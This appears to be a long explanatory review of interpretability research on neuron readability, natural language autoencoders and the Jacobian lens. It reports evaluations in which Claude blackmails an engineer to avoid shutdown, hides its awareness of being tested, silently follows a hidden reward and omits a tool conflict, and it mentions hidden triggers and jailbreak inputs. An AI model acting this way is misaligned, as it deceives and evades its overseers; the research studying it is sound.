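Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders and transcoders because they had largely given up on reading a network's own neurons. Many neurons seemed polysemantic, meaning that each responded to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023 Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small language model on a 14-point scale for how well a person could understand them, and the median score was zero. The same year, an OpenAI project used a language model to write descriptions of neurons and found about 1.7% of the neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

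Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, now thinks the field misread the evidence. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that people can understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If he is right, size alone need not make a network incomprehensible. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability methods, calls the thesis a working hypothesis. By the end of November, three groups had published measurements relevant to it.

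### A neuron for cats and cars

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition. On that account, which concepts share a neuron is more or less arbitrary, so looking at the neuron reveals little. Cammarata thinks the concepts that share a neuron are usually related. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay, Cammarata concluded that the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape common to both.

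Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that responds to one thing starts responding to something similar, and from there to something else. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic.

With enough ingenuity, people can link almost any two concepts, so a plausible story about a trained neuron is weak evidence. Following the neuron through training gives better evidence, because the intermediate stage shows how it got from one concept to the other. Cammarata reports seeing this pattern wherever it was possible to follow neurons in this way.

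Cammarata also withdrew an example that had helped introduce the idea of superposition. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature in an image model, InceptionV1, that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought this stored the car feature for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit that spreads out a feature and then recovers it.

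In the most informative experiment, Cammarata trained InceptionV1 again, keeping the size and training data the same but adding later improvements in network design. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer made sense, but 99% to 100% of those in the new version's last layer were easy to interpret. This suggests that the old design, rather than a shortage of neurons, was the main reason the original neurons were hard to interpret.

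Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. One neuron in a small version responded to many kinds of car, while a large version had separate neurons for specific kinds. Superposition predicts instead that the small versions should combine unrelated concepts, as Elhage and colleagues' toy networks did when they stored five features in two numbers.

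A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose it has two neurons and two features, and stores the features in these directions:

A = (0.71, 0.71), B = (0.71, −0.71)

A neuron can respond equally to two features, A and B, even when the network has room for both and can tell them apart perfectly. As *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains, superposition among neurons implies polysemantic neurons, but not the other way round. Earlier examples of polysemantic neurons therefore did not prove superposition. In a case like this, researchers would still do better to look for directions in activation space than to read single neurons.

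AlexNet, an image model from 2012, seems to be such a case. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared its most important neurons with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The components accounted for more of what the network did, and people in a user study found them easier to understand. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so this fits Cammarata's view that early designs were unusually messy, but it shows that not all neural networks have readable neurons.

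### Neurons in current language models

Most current language models use a kind of neuron with two sets of weights:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the list of numbers the neuron receives, and g and u are its weights. SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into numbers close to zero, so the first factor works as a gate. If g · x is 4 and u · x is −3, the activation is about −11.8. If g · x is −4 instead, the activation is only about 0.2.

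A neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, w, and adds the result to the residual stream. A strong positive activation adds w and a strong negative one subtracts it, so the two can have different meanings. Cammarata calls the two signs poles and counts them separately.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata and colleagues estimated that

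- about 90% of poles have one main job, though many also do minor things related to it,
- about 7% do two related jobs, and
- they do not yet understand the other 2% to 4%.

They found similar results in much larger models, including Kimi K3.

The two projects studied different models with different tools and standards, so the jump from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure how much clearer neurons became in three years. Cammarata also says that the 90% depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its activations looked unrelated to ships until the researchers noticed that the next word was often "boat". Their tool had missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

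Other researchers call much the same behaviour polysemantic. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* examined several kinds of language model and found that even the neurons most closely tied to a concept also responded to others. But each concept tended to produce its own range of activation strengths, with little overlap. A person could therefore still read a neuron with several meanings by checking how active it is.

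### Testing the claim on one model

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, provided the technical evidence that the essay lacked. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts and uses a router to choose a few for each token. They reasoned that neurons could be unreadable in three ways: a single neuron might have no identifiable role, it might respond strongly to a wide range of unrelated inputs, or no description might be precise enough to predict its activity.

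They first set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero on each token, which raised the model's loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2, this rise would lower the typical probability of the right token from 13.5% to 12.8%. On average, the model could therefore predict text nearly as well using only a small part of its neurons on any one token, although the loss may have risen more on rare or difficult text.

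To identify each neuron's role, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. They then grouped its activations into "modes" according to these connections. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers checked what another model could do with the description alone:

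- It could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since a description that mentions Colorado will separate a passage about Denver from a random one without showing how the neuron responds to Utah.
- It could stand in for the neuron. When the researchers removed a neuron and substituted activations predicted from its description, they recovered 73% of the damage that such a substitution could have repaired. This is stronger evidence because it depends on the neuron's effect on the model, but it applies only to strong activations.
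- It could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

Results like these need a control in which the method should find nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard analyses found regions that appeared to respond to emotion. The paper points out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. When Tigges and colleagues analysed the neurons' roles, they included baselines that used random directions in place of neurons, which guards against part of this problem.

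*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to both Goodfire publications, objects to the texts they used. It argues that a theory should be judged by how well it works in unfamiliar situations, and that a description of a neuron should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. It proposes tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. An overseer would care most about such inputs, and attribution graphs have already failed on one of them, the malware request in scrambled capitals.

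### Reading what a neuron adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons contribute to a model's output, whereas most research on neurons has focused on what makes them active. They did the research at Anthropic, Shone through the company's fellowship programme.

One example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. It is strongly active in a prompt about a tool for cracking passwords and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs make it look polysemantic, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output, because the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John. An earlier automatic description, based only on what activated the neuron, did not mention John.

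Shone and Dunlap tested three common objections to reading neurons:

| Objection | What they found |
|---|---|
| A neuron mixes unrelated concepts | It contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer |
| The representation of a concept changes from layer to layer | A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers |
| Facts are spread over many neurons | Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented related concepts |

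The 1% figure does not directly confirm Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron could contribute one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another without ever contributing both at once. The finding about facts also means that someone who wants to remove a dangerous piece of knowledge may have to change a great many neurons, even if they can read all the ones involved.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind had found the same weakness in sparse autoencoders. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons were most useful where nobody had labelled examples. Comparing each neuron before and after further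 training helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seemed to hide it rather than remove it.

### A smaller share of a larger number

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model, so their result cannot show how sparsity changes as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons had to stay active on each token.

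Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that they use all their neurons on every token. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose anyway:

36 × (21.5 / 37.9) ≈ 20

The other families show the same pattern to different degrees:

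| Family | Smallest and largest model | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

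These numbers give both sides some support. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, as Goodfire's account would suggest, and the number needed grows more slowly than the model. But anyone following a computation has to deal with the number of neurons, not the share. If 3% of the neurons needed by the largest Gemma model were unreadable, more than 8,000 neurons would be unexplained on every token. If another hundredfold increase in size multiplied the number needed by the same factor as the last one, the model would need nearly six million neurons per token, though the smallest and largest models in one family are a weak basis for that prediction.

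A question about a single behaviour may involve far fewer neurons. The 2.9% budget has to preserve nearly everything a model does, including its spelling, grammar and factual knowledge. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects, and that neurons gave descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. An overseer asking about one behaviour might therefore have a circuit small enough to read, although subject-verb agreement is much simpler than deception.

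The study also qualifies Goodfire's headline figure of 7.8%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that is active on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. If its neurons are counted too, their method kept about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12%. That is still a small share, so the correction does not overturn the result.

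The router may be responsible for some of the apparent cleanness. A neuron in an expert receives only the tokens the router sends to it. If those tokens are already similar, the neuron will look selective whatever it computes. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering program instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. The study did not include this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed.

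None of these measurements tests whether a person can read the remaining neurons, so the title *LLMs are not already clean* claims more than the results establish. The results show that people have more to read in larger models, which is a different problem from neurons being unreadable. Cammarata's 90% is the subject of a separate study that inneratom-ai has announced.

### What a list of readable neurons leaves out

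Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of neural networks, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. According to *Media Monitor*, Hilton thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure is a judgement, because there is no agreed unit of understanding. It can still be compatible with Cammarata's 90%. Cammarata's figure is about how many parts have a recognisable role, while Hilton's is about how much of the whole computation anyone can explain.

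A made-up example with three neurons shows how far apart these can be. One neuron is active (1) when a request concerns a dangerous chemical, another when the user claims to be a researcher, and the third makes the model refuse. Two networks have the same three neurons but connect them differently:

Network 1: refuse = ReLU(chemical − researcher)

Network 2: refuse = ReLU(chemical + researcher − 1)

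| Request | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| About the chemical, no claim | Refuses | Answers |
| About the chemical, from a claimed researcher | Answers | Refuses |
| About something else, from a claimed researcher | Answers | Answers |

Each of the three neurons has one job and an accurate label, and the labels are the same in both networks. Yet the two networks respond in opposite ways to every request about the chemical. To predict how either will respond, a person has to know how its neurons combine.

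Reading the connections among three neurons is easy, and Tigges and colleagues' modes are a way to do it around one neuron at a time. But the task quickly gets harder as the number of neurons grows. The smallest Gemma model needs 14,000 neurons on a token, which form about 98 million pairs, and the largest needs 286,000, which form about 41 billion. The neurons in most pairs presumably have little to do with each other, but researchers still have to find the pairs that matter. Each layer also has a second part, attention, and a complete list of neurons would not explain how it selects information from earlier tokens.

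An article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread compares a neuron or feature to a variable in a computer program, and the network's parameters to the program's compiled code. By this analogy, readable neurons help a great deal, because a program is very hard to reverse-engineer without knowing what its variables stand for. But a programmer who knows that one variable holds a price and another a date still has to read the code to learn what the program does with them.

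Biology offers a less encouraging comparison. Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, notes that scientists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does and why. Henry does not think this makes the worm a black box. AI researchers have a considerable advantage over biologists who study the worm, since they can record every activation exactly and repeat an experiment as often as they like. But they have about a thousand times as many neurons to account for on a single token of the largest Gemma model.

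Chris Potts, a computational linguist at Stanford, called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. The first criticism has been weaker since October, because Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap, have tested parts of the hunch and found support for them. The second still applies for anyone trying to understand how the parts interact. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata has also said that some readers took the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

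Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much of the work on decomposing models, has changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team's main aim used to be to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as catching misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency, including recent cyber incidents and less informative chains of thought. For example, an investigator who needs to know what a model was "thinking" when it broke into a company's system cannot wait for a complete account of its parts. The change therefore does not imply a judgement about whether neurons are readable.

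## Translating a model's internal states into words

An investigator who has no time to trace circuits might settle for translating a model's activations into English. Researchers at Anthropic published two methods for doing this in 2026. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in several short paragraphs, and the Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of single words. For both methods, an "activation" is the full list of numbers in the residual stream at one token and one layer.

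### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

It is hard to train a model to describe activations because nobody has a set of correct descriptions to train it on. *LatentQA*, an earlier method, trained a decoder on questions whose answers could be worked out in advance, for example because the model had been given a particular instruction. The decoder can then answer questions about other activations, but a question can suggest its own answer. If someone asks whether a model represents the user as a Russian speaker, the decoder may just make a plausible guess based on the question.

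Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, managed without correct answers by translating in both directions. They start with two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only that description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the average squared error:

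L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, z is the verbalizer's description, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's version of the activation. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations differ from the average by a squared distance of 0.50, and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the score is 0.70.

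This loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even to be in English, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score rose. The researchers therefore gave both copies a warm start. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and summarize what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. Then they trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4.

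Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that led to good reconstructions, with a penalty to keep its writing from drifting too far. The score rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on their meaning rather than on a hidden code.

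In the warm start, the verbalizer learned to write by imitating another model's guesses about what a model might be thinking, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The score measures how well another network can rebuild the activation from the verbalizer's statements, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of them are true.

### From rabbit to mouse

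The first test returned to the couplet in which a line ending in "grab it" leads to one ending in "rabbit". At the line break, the description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation mentioned rabbits repeatedly. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the line break:

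Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original)

new h = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. With a large enough α, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse" about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where earlier research had located the planned rhyme.

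The experiment shows that the descriptions have some connection to what the model writes next. But the researchers had put the word "mouse" into the description, and that alone may have pushed the model towards saying it.

A second experiment largely avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a line of code in its instructions rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers more often. Steering it in a random direction had less effect. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used in choosing, although the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt and the researchers had trouble reproducing it through Anthropic's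 public service.

### Why Claude answered in Russian

The most convincing case involves a fault that nobody understood at first, in which early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the word "vodka" in the user's message might have explained the Russian reply, but the descriptions of the model's internal states mentioned Russian well before that word appeared. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly referred to the language of the coming reply and hardly ever to other foreign languages.

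The model appeared to be searching for signs of the user's "real" native language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data. Accepting this result doesn't require trusting the descriptions, because the data confirmed it. The result is evidence that the method can suggest good hypotheses, which is a weaker claim than that it can reliably read a model's thoughts.

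### Suspicion that the model does not write down

Developers need to know whether a model behaves well in a safety test because it has recognised the test. To look for such recognition, the researchers took descriptions of the model's internal states at 50 random tokens of each response and had another model check whether any of them suggested that it knew it was being tested. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports such signs in 16% of cases in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, although Claude never wrote that it suspected a test there. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark, and below 1% for real conversations.

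Counting a response if any one of 50 descriptions mentions a test could exaggerate the problem. If one description in 200 did so by mistake, independently of the others, this rule would flag 22% of responses:

1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

The low figure for real conversations suggests that mistakes are much rarer than that, at least on ordinary text. They could be more common on prompts that merely look like exam questions.

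Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that ought to affect that suspicion. Steering the model towards an internal representation of being tested raised the measured awareness in all six evaluations, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged, though several of these differences were small enough to be noise.

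In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the method detected less suspicion of being tested than Claude had openly expressed in writing. The 50 tokens it examined apparently missed the short passage where Claude voiced its doubts. The researchers therefore recommend using the figures to compare tests, not to estimate how often a model believes it is being tested.

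### Confabulation in the translation

The descriptions often contain false statements. One description for the rabbit couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, got the subject right but named a source the passage did not mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a model compare such claims with the original text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect varied too much to be a good test of any single claim.

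The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training, even as the reconstructions improved. One likely reason is that a false detail can still help the reconstructor. For example, a description that names the wrong king from the right dynasty may lead to almost the same activation as the correct name would. The loss penalises a falsehood only to the extent that it worsens the reconstruction.

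All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can read. A claim that the model "feels manipulated" can't be checked against the text, and the error rate for such claims is unknown. Researchers, and the auditing agents that now use the method, therefore have to treat a description as a lead and look for other evidence. They also have to choose which tokens to describe, because each description takes about 500 tokens to write, and describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

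### The Jacobian lens: a direction for every word

The second method uses no writer that could invent a sentence. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked which words a model becomes more likely to write, now or later, if an activation changes slightly. For a single prompt, a Jacobian gives most of the answer. It is a table of how much each number in the final residual stream changes for a small change in each number at an earlier layer. The researchers averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts and many pairs of token positions:

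J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ at or after t

Here ℓ is the layer, t is the token where the change happens and t′ is a token it might affect. Multiplying the model's output weights, W, which give each token in the vocabulary its score, by J(ℓ) gives one direction in the activations of layer ℓ for every token. To read an activation h, the researchers compute

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ)h))

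where norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The words at the top of the list are the reading.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the paper's title. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the averaging the conceptual heart of the method. In any one prompt, an activation may affect a word for reasons specific to that prompt. Averaging across prompts leaves the words that the activation disposes the model to say in general. On this account, the lens measures what the model is ready to say, which is only part of what it represents.

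Including later tokens also matters, as Neel Nanda explains in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of reviews that Anthropic invited. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" and other facts about the player, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. A method that considered only the next word could easily miss it.

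The J-space is the researchers' name for the activations they can build from a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. The method also relies on rough approximations. *Trying to grok Anthropic's global workspace paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the lens makes an unjustified assumption by treating a whole activation as if it were a small change from zero. Interventions can partly answer that objection, because they test what a direction does regardless of how the researchers found it.

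### Soccer, spiders and France

To swap two concepts, the researchers measure how much of each direction an activation contains and exchange the two amounts:

new h = h + (c₂ − c₁)v₁ + (c₁ − c₂)v₂

If an activation contains 5 units of the "soccer" direction v₁ and 1 unit of the "rugby" direction v₂, the swap removes 4 units of soccer and adds 4 of rugby. The rest of the activation stays the same. Three of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5:

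| Task | Swap | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think of a sport, then name it | soccer and rugby | Soccer | Rugby |
| Give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs | spider and ant | 8 | 6 |
| Give the capital, language and continent of France | France and China | Paris, French, Europe | Beijing, Chinese, Asia |

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) argues that the sport experiment shows the J-space doesn't merely record a decision made elsewhere. That is correct, but this is the least surprising of the three results, since the researchers chose the "rugby" direction because it makes the model more likely to say "rugby".

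The spider experiment is more informative because neither "spider" nor "ant" appears in the prompt or the answer. A later step in the model must have used the swapped animal to retrieve the number of legs. On 50 such two-step questions, swapping in a randomly chosen alternative produced the matching answer 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The "ant" direction might have contained a little of "6", in which case the experiment would have changed the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by also swapping the answers. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model's layers than swaps of the answer, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then determines the number of legs.

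The France experiment tests whether different parts of the model use the same representation. One edit correctly changed the answers to several questions, so the model was not using a separate copy of the country for each. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, however, the expected answer ranked first only 76 times, or 101 times when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap, and number words did worst.

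In a further experiment, researchers split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. When the model had to name an item from a category, swapping the J-space part brought the new word into its top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

Outside Anthropic, the evidence is more mixed. Nanda and two junior researchers tried the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and reproduced what Nanda considers the core claims. Their experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, as one would expect if the intermediate direction contained some of the answer. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, with closely linked pairs such as France and Paris. Until someone repeats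 the test with harder questions, the claim about intermediate steps rests mainly on results from Claude.

### What Claude loses without its J-space

To remove the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the ten most active word directions at every token across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was already likely to output next, so that the deletion would disrupt its reasoning and not just its output.

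Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, and its scores hardly changed on multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, or finding an answer in a passage. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero in the strongest version of the experiment. On summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets, it did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school mathematics problems dropped much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the written steps replaced the ones it could no longer hold internally.

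A test with a Spanish passage shows the same division within one example. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence.

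The word "Spanish" was visible through the lens in all these tasks, including those where changing it made no difference. A word's appearance in the lens therefore does not show that the model is using it for the task. Conversely, when the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in about the right place without any number appearing in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the number did appear, and changing it changed the answer.

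### How much follows from the training

A sceptic might say that none of this should be surprising in a model trained to predict words. Gurnee and colleagues themselves suggest that a model may store intermediate results in a word-like form because it must eventually turn them into text.

Nanda gives a fuller version of this argument. A model that takes several steps in one forward pass has to keep the intermediate results in the residual stream. If many circuits need the same concept, sharing one direction for it is efficient. Any direction would work, but a model often uses a concept to output the word for it. Over many examples, training should therefore strengthen the part of the direction that leads to that word, while more arbitrary directions cancel out.

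Nanda offers this as a reason to believe the finding, which seems right, since a predictable effect can still be useful. But the lens can only output words, so a list of words is no evidence that the model thinks mainly in words. The definition of the lens did not, however, guarantee that later steps of reasoning would use these directions.

In *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, izaktait disputes the comparison with a brain. He or she argues that information in a transformer only moves forward through the layers, so nothing is broadcast back, and that "J-space" is just a term for the spaces between layers. This is a fair objection to the word "workspace", but it does not explain why replacing the concept of a spider with that of an ant inside the model changes the number of legs it gives. Dehaene and Naccache accept the comparison but also count the lack of internal loops as a key difference.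 They add that 25 simultaneous concepts may be an overestimate, since the lens counts output tokens and several tokens can belong to one idea.

If word-like directions are a product of training on text, different training could weaken them. Nanda is unsure how well language-based methods would work on models trained extensively to reason through activations instead of written text. Poor performance on such models would be a serious limitation if designs like the one reported for GPT-6 Astra become common.

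### Mechanism, or a better post-hoc explanation?

A natural language autoencoder produces a post-hoc explanation of an activation instead of an output. A separate network, the verbalizer, writes the explanation and may add its own inferences, and nobody can tell which part of the activation led to a given sentence. The explanation still has an advantage over Claude's false account of adding numbers by carrying the one. The verbalizer's training rewards descriptions from which another network can rebuild the activation, whereas nothing tied Claude's account to its activations.

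Descriptions of Opus 4.6's internal states helped researchers find the mechanism behind one of its answers. The researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers followed up on this hypothesis with an attribution graph, which showed that features for a number ending in 91 had outweighed features for one ending in 92.

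The Jacobian lens gets closer to the mechanism because researchers can change the directions it identifies and observe the result. But, as Nanda points out, it finds a model's variables, not its algorithms. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. This is good evidence about the order of the steps, but it doesn't explain how the model got from 4 and 17 to 21. Explaining that would require tracing a circuit, as in the two-path account of 36 + 59.

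A list of words also lacks grammar, so it doesn't show how the words relate. Suppose the lens shows "user", "deceive" and "plan". The model may be planning to deceive the user, or it may suspect that the user plans to deceive it. An overseer would respond very differently to these two cases but couldn't tell them apart from the list alone.

Even the results of interventions can be ambiguous when a model writes at length. In the blackmail scenario, Gurnee and colleagues removed directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" from Sonnet 4.5. Attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs, though the model still refused in most of them. The researchers concluded that awareness of the test had been restraining the model. Nanda thinks this awareness probably had some effect, but he suggests a simpler explanation based on what the model wrote. Removing the directions also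 made it much less likely to write that the scenario was a test, and the absence of that sentence could have changed everything it wrote afterwards.

### Thoughts without a word

The lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so "prompt injection" (hiding instructions in material a model reads) appears as two separate words that a person must connect. A more abstract concept may be spread over many tokens or match none of them. Gurnee and colleagues have begun to derive directions for longer phrases. Natural language autoencoders can already describe a concept in a sentence, but only if the verbalizer can put it into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to name the trigger, even where other methods can detect it. A concept that people have no word for would be even harder to describe.

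Neither method gives a clear warning when this happens, because the verbalizer always writes something and a ranked list always has a first word. The reconstruction score shows that 20% to 40% of the variance is missing, but not whether the missing part is noise or a plan. Even a small share of the variance can matter, since two-step reasoning depends on the J-space, which accounts for less than a tenth of it.

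This kind of translation would also miss some thoughts that have words. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a model might practise a harmful behaviour until it became as automatic as breaking a line of text and no longer passed through the J-space.

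## Arguments that a superintelligence would be too complex or too alien to understand

If a model uses a concept that has no human word, neither a written description of its activations nor a list of words will reveal it. That is one reason to doubt that people could understand a superintelligence. Others are the sheer size of such a system and the limits of what any program can check. These arguments have different force depending on how much someone is trying to understand:

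- **Everything:** what the model does on every possible input, and how.
- **One decision:** why the model gave a particular output for a particular input.
- **One property:** whether a specific statement about the model is true, for example that it never uses an applicant's recorded race.

A single property can be easy to check even in an enormous model. Suppose a lending network has an input for race, and every weight on that input is zero. The recorded race then cannot affect any decision, and a person can confirm this by reading those few weights and ignoring a trillion others. It would be much harder to check that the network never infers race from an address.

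### The length of a complete explanation

A file of a model's parameters, together with the program that runs them, is a complete and exact account of what the model does. Nobody could read it. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter and five bytes per English word, a model with a billion parameters works out as follows:

1 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 2 gigabytes ≈ 400 million words

400 million words ÷ 250 words per minute = 1.6 million minutes ≈ 3 years

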